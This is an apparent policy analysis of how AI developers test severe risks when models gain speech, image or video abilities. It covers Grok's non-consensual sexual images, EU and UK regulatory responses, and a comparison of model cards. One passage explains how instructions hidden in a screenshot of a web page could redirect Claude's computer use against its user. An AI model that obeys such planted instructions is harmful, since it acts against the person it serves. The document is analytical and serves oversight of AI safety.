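It is doubtful that xAI's framework would have required a test. The *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) had two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The company kept both in its *Frontier AI Framework* (xAI, 2025), dated 31 December, the day the flood of images began. Altering a photograph to undress someone is malicious use in the ordinary sense. But the framework's statement of scope mentions only the narrower category of catastrophic risk defined in Californian law and adds that the policy isn't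 limited to it, so a company could read the 'policy' as either covering such images or leaving them out.

In the edition of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) writes that it focuses particularly on malicious use and on the circumvention of safeguards, for example through jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The events on X hardly involved circumvention, since simple requests were enough. Vergnolle argues that the company deliberately removed safeguards or chose not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

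### The duty to assess before deployment

The European Union already had a law that could apply, the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. They must also do another assessment before introducing a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This duty concerns what happens when a function reaches a very large number of people, and it doesn't depend on computation or on a model's scientific knowledge.

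On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X produced a separate risk report on Grok and sent it to the Commission before deploying these functions. Failing to do so would be an infringement in itself, whatever images Grok went on to produce.

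Vergnolle discusses three annual risk reports that X filed. None mentions Grok as a potential risk, and one classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. As with the developers' frameworks, the company first decides what the assessment covers, but here a regulator can overrule it.

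According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X has since acknowledged in its 2026 report that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But X mostly treats this as a risk from pictures that people make elsewhere and then post on the platform.

The Commission had not announced a decision by early December 2026, more than ten months after it opened the case. In Britain, Ofcom began an investigation in January and wrote in October that it would now determine from the evidence it had collected whether X had complied with the Online Safety Act. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X did not comply, it must issue a provisional view and let the company respond before making a final decision.

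Ofcom could not investigate how people created illegal images in Grok's separate app, because the Act does not fully cover chatbots. It secured changes to the app through talks with the company, now called SpaceXAI. In January SpaceXAI blocked the app from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothes, and it later stopped users with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with it. Such restrictions need checking, because Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented (cited in The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*).

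### The European ban on intimate imagery

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, traces the ban to the outrage over Grok.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps covers realistic images, video and audio, according to Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026), and it applies both to people who use a system for the banned purposes and to companies that provide one. A general image generator remains legal if it has adequate technical safeguards when the provider places it on the market. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. For this one kind of harm, the law therefore requires adequate safeguards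 before release, even if the developer's own framework doesn't cover it. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Much will depend on what counts as "adequate". In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, the filters missed violating images in 0.87 per cent of attempts. At that rate, 1.8 million attempts would still have produced nearly 16,000 violating images. A regulator could reasonably accept this as a great improvement or reject it as far too many. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

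On the first day of enforcement, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a finding by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation reported by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

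### Product policy or a duty before launch

There is a good case for leaving all these harms to ordinary product policy. A company that put every misuse of a photograph through its process for catastrophic risk would have less attention left for biological weapons. Sexual deepfakes and cloned voices are also easier to test for. A developer needs only an afternoon to measure how often its filters fail, and it can correct the failures after release, which is not possible with an epidemic. OpenAI dealt with voice imitation in GPT-4o before the public heard the model, even though no tracked category required it to.

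This arrangement is weak because it depends on the company wanting to do the work. OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing capability evaluations for its tracked categories, which don't include emotional reliance, so it could stop publishing its emotional reliance scores without breaking that commitment. Correction after release also comes too late for some victims, because a fake nude can circulate for years after the company improves its filter. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, making this argument for the ban and saying that removing such content once the harm is done is far from enough.

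Adding a category to the frameworks would probably not have prevented what happened on X, because xAI would have written the category, set its threshold and judged its own results. Even a legal duty to assess the risk beforehand didn't prevent it, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or only vigorous enforcement of those it has. The answer depends partly on how quickly regulators act. X's users made the images in nine days, and the Commission has been investigating for more than ten months, so a penalty can only influence what a company does before its next launch.

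Regulators can shorten that delay by treating a missing assessment as an offence in itself, without waiting for victims to come forward. Ofcom moved in this direction on 6 October 2026, when it opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of its Instagram Instants feature before launching it. Developers can apply the same principle with little effort by requiring a short written assessment of impersonation, sexual imagery and dependence whenever a model gains a voice or the ability to edit pictures. The European ban requires safeguards only for sexual and intimate material, so it would not cover someone using a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for money.

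## What other developers tested when they added modalities

Google DeepMind's dated index, *Model cards*, lists eleven cards for models that produce speech, pictures or video, all published or updated between November 2025 and November 2026. That is nearly one a month, too often for any company to run an eight-week laboratory trial before each release, so developers have to rely on earlier results for most releases. Developers differ in whether they say they do this and in the reasons they give.

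The comparison below uses four labels. One release can have several, because a developer may treat biology differently from cybersecurity.

- Tested: the developer measured a severe risk with the new input or output in use.
- Carried over with a reason: the developer relied on earlier results, or argued that the model could not pose the risk, and explained why.
- Carried over without a reason: the developer relied on earlier results and gave no explanation.
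- Nothing published found: the public documents for the release don't address the severe risks.

A company that has published no test results may still have tested the model. It may have kept the results private for security reasons or never written them up.

### Google's voice models

In August 2026 Google DeepMind described three models under the name Gemini 3.5 Audio. Live Translate translates speech into speech in another language, while Transcribe and Transcribe Live turn speech into text. Google built all three on Gemini 3 Pro, and they take in sound natively. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) reports no tests for severe risks in speech. Google relied instead on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most generally capable models at the time, neither of which had reached a Critical Capability Level.

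These levels are Google's counterpart to OpenAI's thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, written under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The framework applies them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, machine learning research, and harmful manipulation.

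Google justified relying on the two other models by saying that the audio models had no "meaningful new" capabilities relevant to the levels and no material increase in performance. This closely follows the trigger in version 3 of its framework. Two months earlier, the June edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) gave a different reason, saying only that Live Translate was "less capable" than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had tested in Deep Think mode, a setting for longer reasoning.

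Google's August reason, that speech added nothing relevant, is better than the argument that the model is weaker overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A weaker model can still do something that a stronger one can't, and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't speak. Google doesn't explain how it established that speech added nothing relevant, but the claim is plausible for a translator, since a system that repeats people's words in another language seems unlikely to teach anyone virology.

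It is less obvious for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google released in March 2026. Flash Live holds a conversation, accepts speech and live video, and can call software tools. Like the June card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) gives the reason that the model is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google built Flash Live on Gemini 3 Pro, but the results it cites come from a third, more capable model. If that model stays below a given capability level, Flash Live should too. This argument is good for cybersecurity and AI research, because a fast voice model is unlikely to outperform a slower one that reasons at length. It is weaker for biology and manipulation, where live video or voice could add risks that a ranking by general ability doesn't capture.

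The card doesn't give the evidence for the ranking. Its charts compare Flash Live with other voice models and don't include Gemini 3.1 Pro. They show that Flash Live's score on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about recordings, rose from 70.5 per cent with minimal thinking to 95.9 per cent with high thinking. Google doesn't say which setting it used when it judged Flash Live less capable, though the judgement is probably right for both.

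For another chart, Google took a written test of function calls for travel booking, converted each prompt to synthesised speech and kept the original scoring. Google could convert many biology questions the same way, but the card includes no such test.

The voice cards also contain no scores for content safety. They list types of work, such as human evaluations by specialist teams and reviews before release. OpenAI took steps to remove personal details from users' recordings before using them to test GPT-Live, so privacy doesn't have to stop a developer from testing on real speech.

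Google and OpenAI also classify unintended voice changes differently. Google's June card for Live Translate says that voices may shift after a pause, change gender or get stuck on one speaker during a rapid exchange. Google measured this drift as part of how natural the speech sounded. OpenAI, which was worried about imitation of real people, treated GPT-4o's voice changes as a safety matter. It might be worth checking Live Translate for imitation risks too, since it can speak in the wrong person's voice.

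The August audio card refers readers to the November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro card for mitigations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, also from August, mentions that the company had recently strengthened its mitigations for severe risks. Readers of the audio card can't tell whether the stronger mitigations also apply to speech.

### Google's image models

Google's Gemini image models are native too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) reuses the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro because the image model is "less capable". *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) reuses the same results but says that the image model is "likely to perform similarly".

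Similar capability is a weaker reason than lower capability. If a text model scores 56 on a biology test with a threshold of 60, a less capable model would also score below the threshold, but a similar one might score 61. Google doesn't say in the image card how far Gemini 3.1 Pro is from each level, so readers have to look that up elsewhere to judge whether "similarly" is reassuring.

Both reasons also rely on comparing an image generator with a model that can't produce images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes that model as natively multimodal, but the model outputs only text. The comparison can therefore cover what the image generator knows but not how useful its diagrams are.

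Google's own quality scores show that it is hard to call one image model "less capable" than another without naming the task. The scores use Elo, a system borrowed from chess that turns many side-by-side comparisons into one number per model. In the June results for general image generation, the small Flash-Lite model scored 1,059 with thinking switched on, and Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1,018. On the usual Elo scale, a 41-point lead means that raters would prefer the small model's picture about 56 per cent of the time. Seven months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) had called the larger model the company's most advanced for image generation. The larger model did lead in general editing, with 1,054 to the small model's 983.

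Accuracy in infographics matters more for biology, and Google reports a large improvement in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, scored 881. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 1,074, or 1,114 with thinking and web search for text and images. On the usual Elo scale, raters would prefer the newer model with those features to the older one about 79 per cent of the time. OpenAI's expert had found some risky infographics from Images 2.0 in April, but Google doesn't mention a similar review in its June card.

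Google's June comparison includes a model labelled "GPT 2", probably the one behind Images 2.0, which scored 1,122 for general image generation at its low setting. Raters would prefer it to Flash-Lite Image about 59 per cent of the time, so the two are fairly close in general quality, though they may be further apart in scientific accuracy. Google lists blurred small text, confusion between left and right, and limited world knowledge among its models' faults, and any of these could ruin a laboratory diagram. Google also had less reason to worry, because its text model had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels, whereas OpenAI was already treating its leading text models as High in biology.

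The image cards describe more safety work than the voice cards. Specialist teams looked for weaknesses, and evaluators outside the development team assessed the models independently, but the results have not been published. The Flash-Lite Image card gives 130 quality scores with margins of error, but no safety score.

### A Gemini model that makes video

Google released Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a network that accepts text, pictures, sound and video and produces video with sound. According to Google, it combines "Gemini's intelligence" with the company's generative media models. Google's index groups it with Gemini, but lists the older Veo models, which generate video by diffusion, with the company's music and image generators.

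The May card for Omni Flash has no section on severe risks, although the cards for Google's voice and image models do. Google can't easily justify the omission by arguing, as OpenAI did for Sora in 2024, that scientific knowledge is outside the model's scope. Google links to the Gemini 3 Pro report in the card but doesn't say that it relied on that report's results for Omni Flash, so "nothing published found" fits better than "carried over without a reason".

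The card reports a good deal of work on content. Google used human and automated red teaming to look for deliberate misuse and for failures in ordinary use, and added a watermark, SynthID, that identifies generated videos. Omni Flash can also change what a person says in an existing video, but Google restricted this ability while it worked out how to offer it responsibly. That was a sensible precaution against impersonation, which falls outside most of the severe-risk categories.

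Google put Omni Flash into the Gemini app, YouTube and two creative tools before publishing any capability results, which it planned to share when developers got access. The model's stated weaknesses, such as complex motion and accurate text, suggest that its laboratory demonstrations would often be wrong, but they can't show how often.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* says that the later version can answer in text as well as video. Testers may now be able to type their existing biology and cybersecurity questions into the video model and mark its written answers.

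Google updated the Omni Flash card in August and has since published cards for Omni 1.2 Flash, a new generation of audio models and a new image generator. Those newer cards are the place to start for how Google assesses its current models, because its reasons have already changed once between two editions of the same card.

### Pictures as input to Claude

Anthropic added image input in March 2024 with the Claude 3 models. A single network takes both text and images as input and produces text. For that release, Anthropic ran a safeguard evaluation that checked refusals on several hundred prompts combining text and images.

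Anthropic later added images to its biology tests too. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, includes SecureBio's virology questions with images and FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers. Both are capability evaluations, so the label "tested" applies to image input in biology. They don't measure how much the images add, but they avoid the problem of assessing a model only in text and then letting users send it photographs.

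Image input created another risk when Anthropic let Claude operate a computer in October 2024. Claude took screenshots, worked out where the buttons were, and sent mouse clicks and keystrokes. If a web page in a screenshot contained a stranger's instruction, Claude might follow it as if the user had written it. Developers call this prompt injection, and someone can use it to attack the user through an image.

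In *Developing a computer use model* (2024), Anthropic reported that it had assessed whether computer use increased the severe risks covered by its scaling policy and found that the model still needed only its existing level of safeguards. It also argued that it was better to introduce the skill while models were fairly weak, so that people could find problems before the stakes rose. The same argument could apply to speech or video, but it depends on the developer reassessing the skill when a stronger model gets it.

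Anthropic added a voice mode to Claude's phone apps in May 2025. Its developer documentation at the time listed text and images as inputs and text as the only output, so the voice mode probably transcribed the user's speech, passed the text to Claude, and converted the written reply to speech. If so, the typed capability tests applied to the same model that wrote the spoken answers. Claude had no image generator then, but it could write code that draws a picture. A typed test can measure whether Claude knows enough to write such code, but someone would still have to look at the drawing to judge whether it helps.

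### Meta's different answers for biology and cybersecurity

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models, released in September 2024, nearly isolate the effect of adding image input. Meta trained extra components to read images and added them to its finished Llama 3.1 text models without changing the language models' weights. On text-only prompts, the models should therefore behave as before, and the earlier assessment results should still hold.

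Meta treated chemical and biological weapons separately from cyberattacks when it assessed Llama 3.2 Vision. According to the model card, the company ran additional targeted evaluations for chemical and biological weapons and found it unlikely that image understanding had increased the model's scientific capabilities compared with Llama 3.1. It ran no new uplift study for cyberattacks because it thought that vision generally had little bearing on them.

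On biology, Meta was right to ask whether the new input added anything to the text model, but it did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how thoroughly it had checked. The argument about cyber risk was reasonable for a model that answered questions in 2024, but it would be less convincing for one that reads screenshots and controls a computer, as Claude began to do a month later.

In June of that year Meta had taken a more cautious approach to output. Its research model Chameleon could accept and produce both text and images, but the version Meta released accepted both and produced only text. Meta said that risks remained and that it was not releasing the image generator at that time. Withholding an output removes the need to assess it for the public release, but users lose the useful images too. It is also one of the few precautions that don't depend on a filter when a developer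 releases open weights, which anyone can download and change.

Meta trained Llama 4, released in April 2025, on text and images together from the beginning. A developer that does this has no earlier text-only version to compare with and has to decide from the start which tests should include images. Meta has since moved on to its Muse models, which its 2024 judgement about Llama doesn't cover.

### xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Qwen

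xAI's Grok 4.20 accepts text and images and answers in text. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, so xAI assesses a category that OpenAI dropped. The names of the categories alone don't reveal whether testers used pictures. A biology score could come entirely from typed questions, even for a model that can look at a photograph of a failed culture.

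xAI also has a voice system and an image generator, Grok Voice Agent and Grok Imagine, which appear in Google's comparisons. The Grok 4.20 results can't stand for either without a further argument, because that model has neither output. The sexual images that Grok made of real people around the New Year of 2026 involved altering photographs, which none of the three categories covers.

Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, from early 2025, is a small open-weight model that takes text, images and speech as input. Like Meta, Microsoft froze the original language model's weights. It added separate weights for vision and speech that are used only when needed, so the original model answers typed questions by itself, but the added weights help produce answers to spoken ones. Microsoft therefore had reason to test refusals separately in text, speech and vision, and it did. These safeguard evaluations matter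 less for a model that anyone can retrain to stop refusing.

Amazon published a detailed assessment of Nova Premier in July 2025 under its Frontier Model Safety Framework. The model accepts text, images and video and answers in text. Amazon used automated tests, expert red teaming and uplift studies to assess risks involving weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Its Nova Sonic speech models are separate products. Amazon could use Google's ceiling argument to apply the Premier results to them, but the argument would have the same weakness for harms that depend on a voice.

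Qwen3-Omni, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2025, takes in text, images, sound and video and replies in text or speech. Its "Thinker" processes the input and writes the answer, and its "Talker" turns the answer into speech. The team designed the connection between them so that other software, such as a safety filter, can inspect or change the text before the Talker speaks it. The model therefore keeps the pipeline's advantage for filtering while processing its input natively.

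Anyone who downloads Qwen3-Omni can leave out the filter. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't rely on its safeguards as much as OpenAI or Google can, and capability evaluations matter more. The released weights are at least straightforward to test in text, because testers can type questions to the Thinker and read its answers directly.

### The releases side by side

The table lists the newest releases first. It omits those from xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because the details above don't show clearly which label fits. "Severe risks" means the categories in the developer's framework at the time, or its nearest equivalent. A dash means the details above are inconclusive.

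| Release | New input or output | Tested with it | Other severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.6 (November 2026) | Pictures and animations out | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-Live-1.1 (October 2026) | Speech in and out | – | News reports give a reassuring result but not the method |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Pictures out | Biology, cybersecurity | Carried over with a reason |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.5 Audio (August 2026) | Speech in, speech or text out | None reported | Carried over with a reason: no relevant new capability |
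| OpenAI, GPT-Live (July 2026) | Speech in and out | None reported | Cybersecurity and self-improvement carried over with a reason, biology without one |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (June 2026) | Pictures out | None reported | Carried over with a reason: less capable |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | Video with sound out | None reported | Nothing published found in the May card |
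| OpenAI, GPT-Realtime-2 (May 2026) | Speech in and out | None reported | Nothing published found |
| OpenAI, Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Pictures out | Biology | Carried over with a reason |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (March 2026) | Speech and live video in, speech out | None reported | Carried over with a reason: less capable |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (February 2026) | Pictures out | None reported | Carried over with a reason: similar performance |
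| OpenAI, Sora 2 (September 2025) | Video with sound out | None reported | Nothing published found |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Pictures in | Biology | – |
| OpenAI, 4o image generation (March 2025) | Pictures out | None reported | Carried over without a reason |
| OpenAI, Sora (December 2024) | Video out | None reported | Carried over with a reason: outside the model's scope |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 Vision (September 2024) | Pictures in | Chemical and biological weapons | Cybersecurity carried over with a reason |
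| OpenAI, GPT-4o voice (August 2024) | Speech in and out | Persuasion | Carried over without a reason, from text tests of the same network |

Five of these releases have a published test of a severe risk in the new modality. Four involve still images, and the fifth is GPT-4o's voice, which OpenAI tested only for persuasion. No voice release in the table has a published biology or cybersecurity test that used speech, and none of the three video generators has a published test for any severe risk.

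Convenience explains part of this. A question with a photograph can have a typed answer, so testers can mark it the same way as a text question, and SecureBio had already written a large set. Generated pictures take more work, but an expert can look through dozens in an afternoon. Speech and video take longer to play back. Methods therefore exist mainly for the modalities that are easiest to test, which are not necessarily the ones that add the most risk.

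The pattern may also reflect which companies are in the table. Both tests of generated pictures come from OpenAI, which had more reason than Google to worry about the knowledge in its text models. A developer may test new outputs more carefully once its text model raises concern, whichever modality it adds. Llama 3.2 is an exception, since Meta looked for extra biological risk from pictures well before models were strong enough to raise that concern.

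Comparison with another model can also work better for added inputs than for added outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts pictures, sound and video, so Google could test it with a video of a laboratory bench and use the result as an upper bound for Flash Live. But Gemini 3.1 Pro can't draw, speak or make a video, so testing it can't show what those outputs add. To assess generated diagrams or spoken conversation, a developer has to test the new model or argue that the output makes no difference to the risk.
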